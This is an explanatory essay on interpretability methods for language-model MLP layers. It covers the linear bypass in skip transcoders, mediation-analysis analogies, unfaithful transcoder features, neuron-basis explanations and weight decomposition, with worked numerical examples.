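Paulo, Belrose and colleagues proposed the skip transcoder in January 2025 to get around a limit on what sparse features can imitate. Within any small region of its input, a typical MLP layer behaves like a linear map with high rank, meaning that it responds to changes in many independent directions. A transcoder with 32 active features has a rank of at most 32.

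Suppose an MLP layer halved all 768 entries of its input. Feature strengths can't be negative, so a transcoder would need two features per entry, one for positive values and one for negative, and about 768 of them would be active at any time. A bypass could do the same job with no features.

McDougall and colleagues give another reason. A model may spread one feature over several layers, and part of what each layer does may be close to a linear map, such as a rotation. If the bypass handles that part, the features can concentrate on what is new or nonlinear. (Shabalin and Piotrowski add a similar linear term to pruned neurons.)

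### "No cost to interpretability"

The January 2025 comparison covered SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders on several models. According to the summary in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), features from both kinds of transcoder were more interpretable on average than SAE features. Ordinary transcoders sometimes reconstructed worse than SAEs, and the linear bypass in skip transcoders fixed this without lowering interpretability scores.

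These scores apply to single features. Typically, a language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short explanation, and then a language model uses the explanation to try to pick out other texts that activate the feature. The bypass is always on, so there are no particular texts that activate it, and it gets no score. The comparison therefore shows that the features stay readable when a bypass is added, but it doesn't show how much of the layer a person can read.

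Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, came close to measuring what a bypass contributes. They trained a skip transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time, on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Replacing the layer with the transcoder raised the model's loss to that of a version trained on a quarter of the data. They then had a language model guess each feature's strength from its written explanation, and used the guesses instead of the real strengths. The loss rose further, to that of a version trained on 10% to 15% of the data, which was only slightly better than their baseline.

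The paper describes this baseline both as predicting that every feature is inactive and as replacing the MLP's output with zeros. These are different experiments for a transcoder with a bypass, because turning off every feature leaves the bypass running, while setting the whole output to zero removes it. The difference in loss between the two would show how much the bypass and the constant contribute. Paulo and Belrose left "a deeper analysis of the skip connection for future work".

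### Known, but not explained

A bypass is in one respect easier to deal with than an error, because anyone with the matrix can compute what the bypass will add on a new input, whereas computing the error requires running the original layer. But a bypass can improve the fit without anyone understanding what its matrix means, just as adding hundreds of control variables to a regression improves the fit even if no one looks at their coefficients.

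A better fit can even go along with a smaller readable share. Suppose a layer's output has a variance of 100, and that the parts below are uncorrelated:

| | Features | Bypass | Error | FVU | Share without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a bypass | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0.25 | 25% |
| With a bypass | 45 | 40 | 15 | 0.15 | 55% |

Training could well produce a shift like this, because the limit on active features doesn't apply to the bypass. If the bypass can carry something, there is little training pressure to represent it with a feature, even if that feature would have been easy to interpret.

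### What one matrix can and can't do

Suppose a direction $p$ marks a plural subject, and the input has a component of 3 along it. A matrix can copy this information (output $3p$), move it to another direction ($3q$) or amplify it ($6q$). It can also suppress the information by outputting $-3p$, which cancels the original $3p$ when the layer's output is added to the residual stream.

Even a purely linear bypass can hold a lot of factual knowledge. If each country has its own direction, and these directions are linearly independent, a single matrix can map France to Paris, Italy to Rome and so on, for up to 768 pairs in Pythia-160M.

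A matrix's output for a combination of inputs is always the sum of its outputs for each input. For example, let $a$ and $b$ each be 0 or 1, and suppose the layer should output 1 only when both are 1. A linear map plus a constant that outputs 0 when neither is 1 and 0 when only one is 1 must also output 0 when both are 1.

A later layer can supply the missing step using only the information the bypass carries. If the bypass writes $a + b$ along some direction, a later neuron that fires only above 1.5 will detect the combination.

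The bypass can also get much of the credit for a nonlinear computation. If the four cases of $a$ and $b$ are equally common, the best linear prediction of "both" is $\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b - \tfrac{1}{4}$:

| $a$ | $b$ | Correct output | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The errors all have size 1/4, so their variance is 1/16, while the output's variance is 3/16. The linear prediction therefore explains two thirds of the variance without computing the combination. Even if a transcoder has no feature for "both", the bypass can lower the FVU on this output from 1 to 1/3. A large contribution from the bypass is therefore not good evidence that the original layer was doing something linear.

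*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives formulas for the best linear and quadratic approximations to an MLP, assuming Gaussian inputs. For a handwritten-digit classifier, which is much simpler than a language model, quadratic approximations explained well over 95% of the variance in the output. Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) built from the linear and quadratic approximations also fooled the original network, so the approximations had captured something that the network uses.

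### Direct and indirect effects

Social scientists use mediation analysis to separate the part of an effect that passes through a measured intermediate step from the part that doesn't. David Kenny, the psychologist who saw nothing mysterious in error terms, has long worked on this method. In the notation of Kenny (2025), $X$ affects a mediator $M$ with strength $a$, $M$ affects the outcome $Y$ with strength $b$, and $X$ also affects $Y$ directly with strength $c'$. In a linear model, the total effect is

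$$c = c' + ab$$

Suppose tutoring leads students to study 4 more hours a week, and each extra hour raises their exam score by 1.5 points. The indirect effect is 4 × 1.5 = 6 points. If tutoring also raises scores by 2 points in other ways, the total effect is 8 points, and study time accounts for 75% of it.

The two effects can have opposite signs. If tutoring made students so tired that its direct effect was −5, the total would be 1 point, and study time would account for 600% of it. Kenny warns against computing this percentage when the total effect is small.

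"Direct" only means that the effect doesn't pass through the measured mediator. If tutoring also makes students more confident, and nobody measures confidence, that path counts as part of the direct effect. Similarly, when the indirect effect is positive, errors in measuring the mediator usually make the direct effect look larger than it is.

In a skip transcoder, the features play the part of the mediators and the bypass that of the direct path. To handle nonlinear models, mediation researchers define the natural direct effect, which is what happens when $X$ changes but the mediator keeps its old value. The natural indirect effect is then what changes when the mediator moves to its new value. *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (2025) gives two versions of each effect, depending on whether the other path keeps its old value or its new one. For a skip transcoder the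 two versions are equal, because its output is a plain sum of the two paths:

$$\hat{y}(x') - \hat{y}(x) = \underbrace{W_{\text{skip}}(x' - x)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{W_{\text{dec}}\big(f(x') - f(x)\big)}_{\text{indirect}}$$

Suppose a transcoder has a single input $x$, one feature $f = \max(0, x - 2)$ and output $3f + 0.5x$. If $x$ rises from 1 to 4, the feature rises from 0 to 2. The output then rises by 6 through the feature (the indirect effect) and by 1.5 through the bypass (the direct effect), for a total of 7.5. If the original layer's output rose by 8, the remaining 0.5 is a change in the error. But if $x$ only rises from 1 to 2, the feature stays off and the whole predicted effect goes through the bypass.

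The comparison fails in an important way. Whether tutoring works by any route besides study time is a fact about students. The division between features and bypass is partly a choice made in training, because any number $x$ equals $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$. In the example, two extra features could replace the bypass without changing the output on any input. The direct share would then fall from 20% to zero. The original MLP layer has no separate linear path either, since everything in it goes through the same neurons. (The model does have a direct path around the layer, but that is the residual stream.)

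Circuit researchers already use some of this vocabulary. In *circuit-tracer*, a software library for drawing circuits, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe an arrow's weight as the direct effect of one node on another. If the transcoders have bypasses, an effect described as direct may have passed through the bypasses of several layers.

### Errors can use the bypass too

In a replication project shared by several labs, Shabalin, Piotrowski, Tigges and colleagues tested whether bypasses improve attribution graphs. A bypass gives a feature "effective decoders" in later layers, so an ordinary transcoder might gain some of the advantages of a cross-layer one with less compute. On GPT-2, skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error for the same number of active features, but their replacement scores were generally worse, except when very few features were active. On Llama 3.2 1B,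 the bypass seemed to help somewhat, but the replacement score was still lower at a given reconstruction error.

Shabalin and colleagues suspect that bypasses pass on errors from earlier layers and amplify their effect. For example, suppose earlier features contribute $(6, 0)$ to a layer's input and earlier errors contribute $(0, 2)$. The layer halves the first entry and doubles the second, and the bypass learns to do exactly the same. The output is $(3, 4)$ and the reconstruction error at this layer is zero, but only the 3 comes from features. The 4 comes from unexplained errors, so the bypass gets credit for it under reconstruction error but not under the replacement score.

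McDougall and colleagues got a more favourable result with Gemma 3 1B on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N". With bypasses, their graphs needed fewer feature nodes to reach a given share of the total influence. This was a single prompt, and the measure may favour bypasses because influence that used to run through a chain of features can now travel along an arrow. The graph then needs fewer nodes even if nobody understands the arrow any better.

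### Subtracting the linear part first

A linear map can also come before the sparse features instead of beside them. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, start from the fact that much of a later layer's activation is carried over from earlier layers. SAEs trained separately on each layer therefore learn the same information again and again. For a pair of layers with activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, they use a regression to find the matrix $A$ and constant $c$ that best predict the later activation from the earlier one, and train the later SAE only on the remainder:

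$$r = h_2 - (A\,h_1 + c)$$

To reconstruct the later activation, they apply the same map to the earlier *reconstruction* and add the later SAE's output:

$$\hat{h}_2 = A\,\hat{h}_1 + c + \hat{r}$$

$A$ is easier to account for than a skip transcoder's bypass because it acts on $\hat{h}_1$, which consists of labelled features and a constant, so one can trace everything $A$ carries to a feature of the earlier layer. A skip transcoder's bypass reads the whole activation, including the earlier errors.

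In Pythia-1.4B, residualized SAEs (ReSAEs) explained 78% to 86% of the variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs, but they preserved the model's predictions better when each SAE received the original activation. When all four SAEs ran in sequence, so that later ones received the results of earlier replacements, ordinary SAEs did better with few active features and ReSAEs did better with 160 or more.

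The results on Gemma 2 9B were clearer. Running ReSAEs in sequence raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 nats, depending on the layers chosen. That is roughly half the increase from ordinary SAEs (1.59 to 2.37 nats), but still large.

In Pythia, with 40 features active, five ReSAE features classified texts with 88% accuracy, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs. But ordinary SAEs were usually better for deleting features tied to a misleading clue without harming the rest of the classification.

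Poduval and colleagues describe the remainder as what is new at a layer. However, this regression is open to omitted-variable bias, because $A$ also captures anything new that is correlated with the earlier activation. Suppose the later activation is the earlier one plus a new part of equal variance, and the new part has a correlation of 0.5 with the earlier activation. The regression then gives a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 1, so the later SAE doesn't receive a component that the layer added, equal to half the earlier activation.

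### Many small maps instead of one

Anthropic researchers have tried replacing an MLP layer with many linear maps that each switch on only in certain contexts. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, call the result a MOLT:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

Each transform $U_tV_t$ is a linear map of limited rank. The vector $e_t$ and threshold $b_t$ determine when it is active, and $\phi$ sets its strength, which is usually zero. A skip transcoder's bypass is like a single transform that can have full rank and is always active.

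On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs beat transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute, judged by reconstruction error and the number of active units. This comparison somewhat favors MOLTs because it counts each transform as one active unit. The transforms in this experiment had ranks of 32 to 512, so a single transform can do far more than a single transcoder feature, and there is more to understand about it.

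The other main result is harder to explain away. Lindsey and colleagues compared how the replacement and the original layer respond to tiny changes in the input on the 18-layer research model. MOLTs matched the original layer's responses substantially better than transcoders did, and transcoders appeared to match them less well as they got larger. A transcoder can respond in no more directions than it has active features, which is the same limit that led to the bypass.

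People can often tell when a transform is active, as with one that was active on full stops and another on Spanish text, but they find it harder to tell what a transform does to its input. The researchers had more success using transforms to label the arrows of attribution graphs, though some labels added little, such as a "France" transform on the arrow from a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. They describe the work as preliminary. They had not yet explored rewriting an SAE's reconstruction error as a sum of pairs, each made up of a feature from the previous layer and a transform applied to it. Doing so might show that some of the error is rare concepts built from common parts.

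### Testing a bypass

Researchers have measured how much a bypass improves a transcoder, but the more direct tests of what it carries are still proposals:

| Test | What it would show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Train with and without a bypass and compare FVU | How much the bypass improves the fit | Run by McDougall and colleagues and Shabalin and colleagues |
| Compare replacement scores | Whether more of the output can be traced to features | Run by Shabalin and colleagues |
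| Share of output variance | How much of the layer's output the bypass supplies | Proposal |
| Main singular directions | What the bypass reads and writes | Proposal |
| Comparison with a linear map derived from the layer's weights | Whether the bypass matches the layer's own linear part | Proposal |
| Ablation | How much the model's behaviour depends on the bypass | Proposal |

The share of variance takes little computation but is easy to misread, because the outputs of the features and the bypass may be correlated. If each output has a variance of 50 and their covariance is −20, their sum has a variance of 50 + 50 − 40 = 60, and each appears to supply 83% of it. A report would need to give the covariance as well.

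Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into steps. Each step reads the input along one direction, multiplies the result by a number called the singular value, and writes it along another direction. If a few steps produced most of the output, a researcher could try to label them by finding SAE features that point the same way. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* suggests a similar way to label the directions in its quadratic approximations, by checking which next tokens each one makes more likely. The singular value alone isn't enough to pick the important steps, because a step's contribution also depends on how much the input varies along the direction it reads. A step with a singular value of 10 that reads a direction with variance 0.01 contributes a variance of 1, while a step with a singular value of 1 that reads a direction with variance 100 contributes 100.

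For the ablation, a researcher would replace $W_{\text{skip}}x$ with its average, measure the KL divergence, and then do the same for the features. Because the two are trained together, one may partly cancel the other, as in the negative covariance example. If so, removing the bypass would also expose feature outputs that it normally cancels, and the measured divergence would overstate how much useful information the bypass carries. Training a second transcoder without a bypass avoids this problem, but it measures how well features can compensate for the missing bypass, not what the bypass did in the first transcoder.

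## Does a small residual, or none, show that the mechanism is right?

Even if a bypass and enough features reduced a transcoder's error to almost nothing, the transcoder could still compute its output differently from the layer it replaces. Social scientists face the same problem with path diagrams, where different arrangements of arrows can fit the same data equally well.

### Different arrows, same fit

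Suppose a survey measures how much people exercise, how well they sleep and how good their mood is, with each variable scaled to a variance of 1. The correlation is 0.6 between exercise and sleep, 0.5 between sleep and mood, and 0.3 between exercise and mood. Exercise may improve sleep, which improves mood. A good mood may improve sleep, which leads people to exercise more. Or sleep may affect both exercise and mood. By Wright's rule, the causal diagrams for all three explanations imply a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 between exercise and mood, which matches the survey result.

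| Diagram | Unexplained variance | Effect on mood of one more unit of exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise → sleep → mood | Sleep 0.64, mood 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Mood → sleep → exercise | Sleep 0.75, exercise 0.64 | 0 |
| Exercise ← sleep → mood | Exercise 0.64, mood 0.75 | 0 |

Even the residuals have the same sizes, although they belong to different variables. But a doctor's reason for prescribing exercise for low mood holds only if the first diagram is true.

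Statisticians call these equivalent models. A fit index measures how closely a model's implied correlations match those in the data, so it gives equivalent models the same score, however large the sample. A poor fit can still rule out a model. If exercise and mood both affected sleep and had no other connection, exercise and mood would be uncorrelated, but in the survey they are correlated.

Some researchers run a mediation analysis in both directions and keep the one with the larger indirect effect. This doesn't show which direction is right, because each estimate depends on its own diagram being correct. A perfect fit can be even weaker evidence. Adding a direct arrow from exercise to mood gives the first diagram three coefficients for three correlations, so it would fit any survey. Similarly, a local replacement model matches the original model's output on its prompt whatever transcoder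 it contains.

Interpretability researchers have the advantage of knowing the order in which a network's layers run, so they don't have to guess the direction of causation. They can still get the units and the intermediate steps wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that many false discoveries in the field have to do with identifiability, meaning whether the evidence could settle the question even in principle. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Their analysis, which did not correct for the number of comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper points out that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

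### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a very simple example of a transcoder that gets the right output by the wrong method. The original network takes a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values. It uses two neurons for each number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. A transcoder trained on random inputs finds almost exactly these neurons.

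Olah then repeated one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, many times in the training data. The transcoder developed what Olah calls a datapoint feature, which fires on $p$ and outputs $p$. The original network has no such feature, since it treats $p$ like any other input.

For the first three entries, such a feature could have the strength $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and write along $(1, 1, 1)$. On $p$, its strength is 1 and its output matches the original network's exactly. If the first entry drops to 0.5, the original network outputs $(0.5, 1, 1)$, but the feature outputs $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$.

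The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because it lets the transcoder handle $p$ with one active feature instead of three. If $p$ makes up 5% of the training data, the shortcut reduces the average number of active features per input by 0.1. Olah found that datapoint features appear when the frequency of the repeated input multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty is high enough.

A datapoint feature can be correct. Language models do memorise some passages, and a good transcoder should have features for those. The reconstruction error doesn't show whether the model memorised a passage or only the transcoder did.

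Olah thinks researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what an activation contains, and choosing different readable features just describes the same contents another way. But a transcoder describes how a layer computes its output, and that description can be false. Each transcoder has to match its layer's real output after only one nonlinear step, which somewhat limits how false the description can be. Olah compares this to two sorting algorithms that are probably the same because they have to agree on the contents of memory after every step.

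### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The datapoint feature gives the right output at $p$ but responds wrongly to small changes. A matrix called the Jacobian records these responses. Each entry is a slope, which is how fast one output changes as one input changes. For the first three entries at $p$, the original network and the datapoint feature have the Jacobians

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

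In the original, each output depends only on its own input. In the memorised version, each output depends on all three.

Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty to the training loss for the squared differences between the two matrices:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

In the example, the penalty is 6 because six entries differ by 1. Computing the whole matrix would take far too much computation for a real layer, but we can estimate the penalty with much less by nudging the input in a random direction and comparing how the two outputs change. If the nudge is one unit of the first input, the original's output changes at the rate $(1, 0, 0)$ and the feature's at $(1, 1, 1)$, a squared difference of 2.

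With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared from Olah's toy transcoder, although the ordinary features for those three entries still pointed in slightly wrong directions. Olah presents the result as preliminary and doubts that the match should ever be perfect. If a network spreads one concept over 10 neurons that also represent other concepts, its Jacobian will have one large component for the active concept and nine small ones that are side effects of sharing neurons. A transcoder could also match the Jacobian artificially, using features with very large weights and very high thresholds. These features have steep slopes but are barely active, so a penalty on total activity hardly affects them.

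### Skipping a step

Cross-layer transcoders have more room to depart from the original, because a feature that reads from one layer can write to all the later ones. Take a network of two layers, with weights set by hand, whose inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1. It outputs 1 if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Four neurons in the first layer compare the pairs:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

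One neuron in the second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly. But with enough pressure towards sparsity, it never activated a single feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, in which four features each activated for one of the four inputs whose answer is 1 and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. A circuit diagram based on this transcoder would go from the inputs to the answer in one step, even though cutting the connection between the two layers in the original network destroys the answer.

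Training favours the shortcut because a feature that is already active can write to another layer while adding little to the sparsity penalty, whereas a new feature in that layer adds more. Some versions of the penalty also depend on the length of a feature's output directions, but they use the length of all the directions joined into one vector. A second direction as long as the first then raises the feature's penalty by only 41% (a factor of $\sqrt{2}$), not 100%.

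The problem doesn't show up as reconstruction error on these 16 inputs, but it does on others. A lookup feature could have the strength $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$, which is 1 for one of the 16 inputs and 0 for the rest. If $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the original network outputs 1, but four features of this kind output 0.

Real language models show signs of the same thing, though nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder had far more active features in the first layer than in later layers, often over three times as many. Transcoders that each wrote to a single layer had similar numbers across layers, even when trained together. In two open cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This finding,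 which they call preliminary, is a reason to be cautious about the higher replacement scores of cross-layer transcoders, which come mostly from shorter paths.

### Features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski's main study (October 2026) compares ordinary transcoders with the neurons they replace. It followed reports that circuits made of raw neurons can, in some settings, be as sparse and faithful as circuits made of learned features. The study uses models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, in which a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The researchers count each sign as a separate unit because it responds to a different direction in the input. They keep only the strongest few dozen units for each token and set the rest to zero.

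On its own, this pruning works badly. In Gemma 3 4B it gave an FVU above 1 and a high KL divergence. The researchers then trained a matrix to correct the pruned output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y_{\text{pruned}} + b$$

The KL divergence fell below the transcoders', but the FVU stayed well above theirs. Adding a linear bypass from the layer's input, like the one in a skip transcoder, closed some of the gap in FVU but didn't improve the KL divergence. The same pattern appeared in the other models. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

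The correction matrix is unlabelled and has about 6.6 million entries per layer in Gemma 3 4B. Unlike a bypass, it can't carry information past the neurons, because it only changes the direction in which each kept neuron writes. A more serious concern is that the researchers trained the correction partly on KL divergence, whereas a transcoder usually learns from reconstruction error alone. Some of the neurons' advantage may come from this difference in training.

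Many transcoder features were near-copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, these made up 9% of a transcoder's dictionary but 64% of its activations. In Gemma 3 27B, they made up 37% of the dictionary and 83% of the activations.

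The researchers compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the original layer's by cosine similarity, to check the features against the layer's own computation. The two matrices in Olah's example would score 0.58 on this measure. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. A low score is partly unavoidable, since a few dozen active units can't reproduce a matrix of much higher rank. But in the later layers, the pruned neurons, with no trained correction, matched or beat the full transcoder under the same limit on active units.

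An intervention supported the same conclusion. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small group of neurons at one layer accounts for much of the model's ability to add. Deleting the contributions of the matching neuron features cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other features wrote to the same part of the activation, but none had a strong effect.

The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting point, and counted how many features from one run had a close match in the other:

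| Features in the dictionary | Found in both runs | Found in both runs and copying a neuron | Share of activations from features found in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 30% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 14% |

In the largest dictionary, about 98% of the features had no close match in the other run. The 22,000 that did only slightly outnumber the layer's 20,480 units. The two runs are rather like equivalent models, because a researcher who had trained only one of them would see no sign that most of its features depended on the starting point. Many of the non-neuron features had also stayed close to their random starting directions, which suggests that training had little effect on where they pointed.

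These runs used a TopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of features for each token. Results differed for JumpReLU, the other common design, which gives each feature its own threshold. With a dictionary of 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred in a second run, and at most 13,000 of those copied a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what the other recurring features are. Their Jacobian results come only from JumpReLU transcoders, while the instability is much worse in TopK ones, so they haven't shown that the features that fail to match the Jacobian are the ones that change from run to run.

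Features that don't copy neurons can also represent real concepts. The researchers looked for units that detect common phrases such as "social security". For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder feature in Gemma 3 4B fired most strongly on a text that contained the phrase, compared with 0% for neurons. When the model translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons were active, each with several meanings. Transcoder features isolated the meaning "red" by combining two to four neurons. It remains unclear whether the model itself uses such combinations as units.

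The study is also limited to base models, which haven't been trained to act as assistants, and mostly to English text. Its main comparison uses transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, none of which uses a mixture of experts (an architecture that sends each token through only a few of many small MLPs). The researchers measured faithfulness by how closely slopes match, not by the effect of larger interventions. They looked only at strong neuron activations, and they tested interpretability automatically, without a systematic human study.

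### Explaining the neurons directly

If over half of a transcoder's activity in later layers comes from copies of neurons, one alternative is to study the neurons directly. The output of an MLP layer is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, so an account in terms of neurons starts with no reconstruction error. Cammarata argues for this approach in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire. Researchers turned to learned features because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but Cammarata thinks they misread the classic examples. In the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These estimates depend on the threshold for counting weak activations.

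Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons output as well as what activates them. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John, which seem unrelated if one looks only at what activates the neuron. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

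Reading neurons doesn't get rid of the residual, however. A model has far too many active neurons for anyone to read them all, so researchers keep the strong activations and drop the weak ones. With $a_i$ for a neuron's activation and $d_i$ for the direction it writes along, the layer's output splits into

$$y = \underbrace{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{kept}} a_i\,d_i}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{dropped}} a_i\,d_i}_{\varepsilon}$$

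In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how removing the weaker neurons affects the loss of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

That rise is small, but on the illustrative scaling curve used earlier for SAEs, going from a loss of 2.0 to 2.058 cancels the gain from about a threefold increase in training compute. We also can't infer much about the combined effect of the dropped activations from their individual sizes. Suppose each of the 3,776 dropped neurons adds a vector of length 0.1. If the vectors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out, and their sum has a length of about 6. But if each has a component of 0.01 along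 the same direction, those components add up to about 38.

The experiment covered a single model and left unchanged one expert that is active for every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) therefore measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But larger models have more neurons, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. By this measure, a larger model has more neurons to interpret, even though they make up a smaller share of its total.

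Describing neurons in words leaves a second residual. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe each neuron, then used the descriptions to simulate the neurons' strong activations. Deleting a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and putting the simulated activations in its place repaired 73% of the repairable harm. The other 27% depends on something the descriptions don't capture.

A judge model given the descriptions could also tell, with 95% accuracy, whether a neuron would fire on a passage when the alternative was random text. This is less impressive for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand and the judge is wrong about 5% of both firing and non-firing passages, then out of 100,000 passages it will pick 95 that make the neuron fire and 4,995 that don't.

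All these figures are averages over some collection of text. Responding to Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that Elhage and colleagues wanted interpretability to help anticipate problems in untested situations. Activations that are weak on ordinary text, and can be dropped there without harm, may be strong or important on unusual prompts.

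Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model's behaviour with these neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

### Splitting the weights

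Another way to avoid an approximation is to divide up the network's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part reads the input along one direction and writes along another. The parts never add up to the original exactly, so the researchers define one more, called the Δ-component, to make up the difference:

$$W = \sum_c u_c\,v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

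The sum is exact only because $\Delta$ is whatever the other parts leave out. $\Delta$ is a residual in the weights, and adding it back guarantees a match, just as adding recorded errors to an attribution graph does. Training keeps $\Delta$ small and pushes the model to work without it.

Their target was a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split it into about 10,000 working parts, and a separate network learned to estimate which ones matter for each token. About 205 do on average. The table shows the model's loss with different parts in use, always without $\Delta$ except in the first row, and how much of the original training run would have produced an equally good model:

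| Parts in use | Loss | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important parts only | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8% to 12% |

Leaving out $\Delta$ costs very little. Most of the loss in quality comes from leaving out the parts that supposedly don't matter for the token, which is exactly what a researcher has to do to get a short explanation. (The results are still respectable, since these parts replace nearly all of the model's weight matrices and not just one layer.)

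Bushnaq and colleagues say that a good reconstruction is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. They therefore ask that the error stay small when any combination of the unimportant parts is removed, not only when all of them are. Suppose one part adds 3 to a token's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so an explanation that mentions neither would reproduce the model's answer perfectly. Removing only one changes the score by 3, which shows that the model was using both.

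To test for this, they had an algorithm search for the most harmful way to weaken the supposedly unimportant parts. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160, so the decomposition fails badly under a longer search. They add that complete robustness might not be desirable, because the algorithm can also find combinations that would never arise naturally.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) presents a later method that also divides matrices into parts that read one direction and write another. The method computes a matrix's output from only the parts that are active on a given token, so whatever the inactive parts would have written becomes reconstruction error again.

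Even when the exact weights are known, it can be hard to tell which ones matter. In Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, researchers rewrote a one-layer model as direct links between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The rewritten version matches the original exactly when it includes an error term for the transcoder. Its strongest direct link from the token "IN" to an output raises the probability of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The researchers attribute links like this to superposition. All the model's connections must pass through a small residual stream, which makes some of them large by accident. Other parts of the model normally outweigh them.

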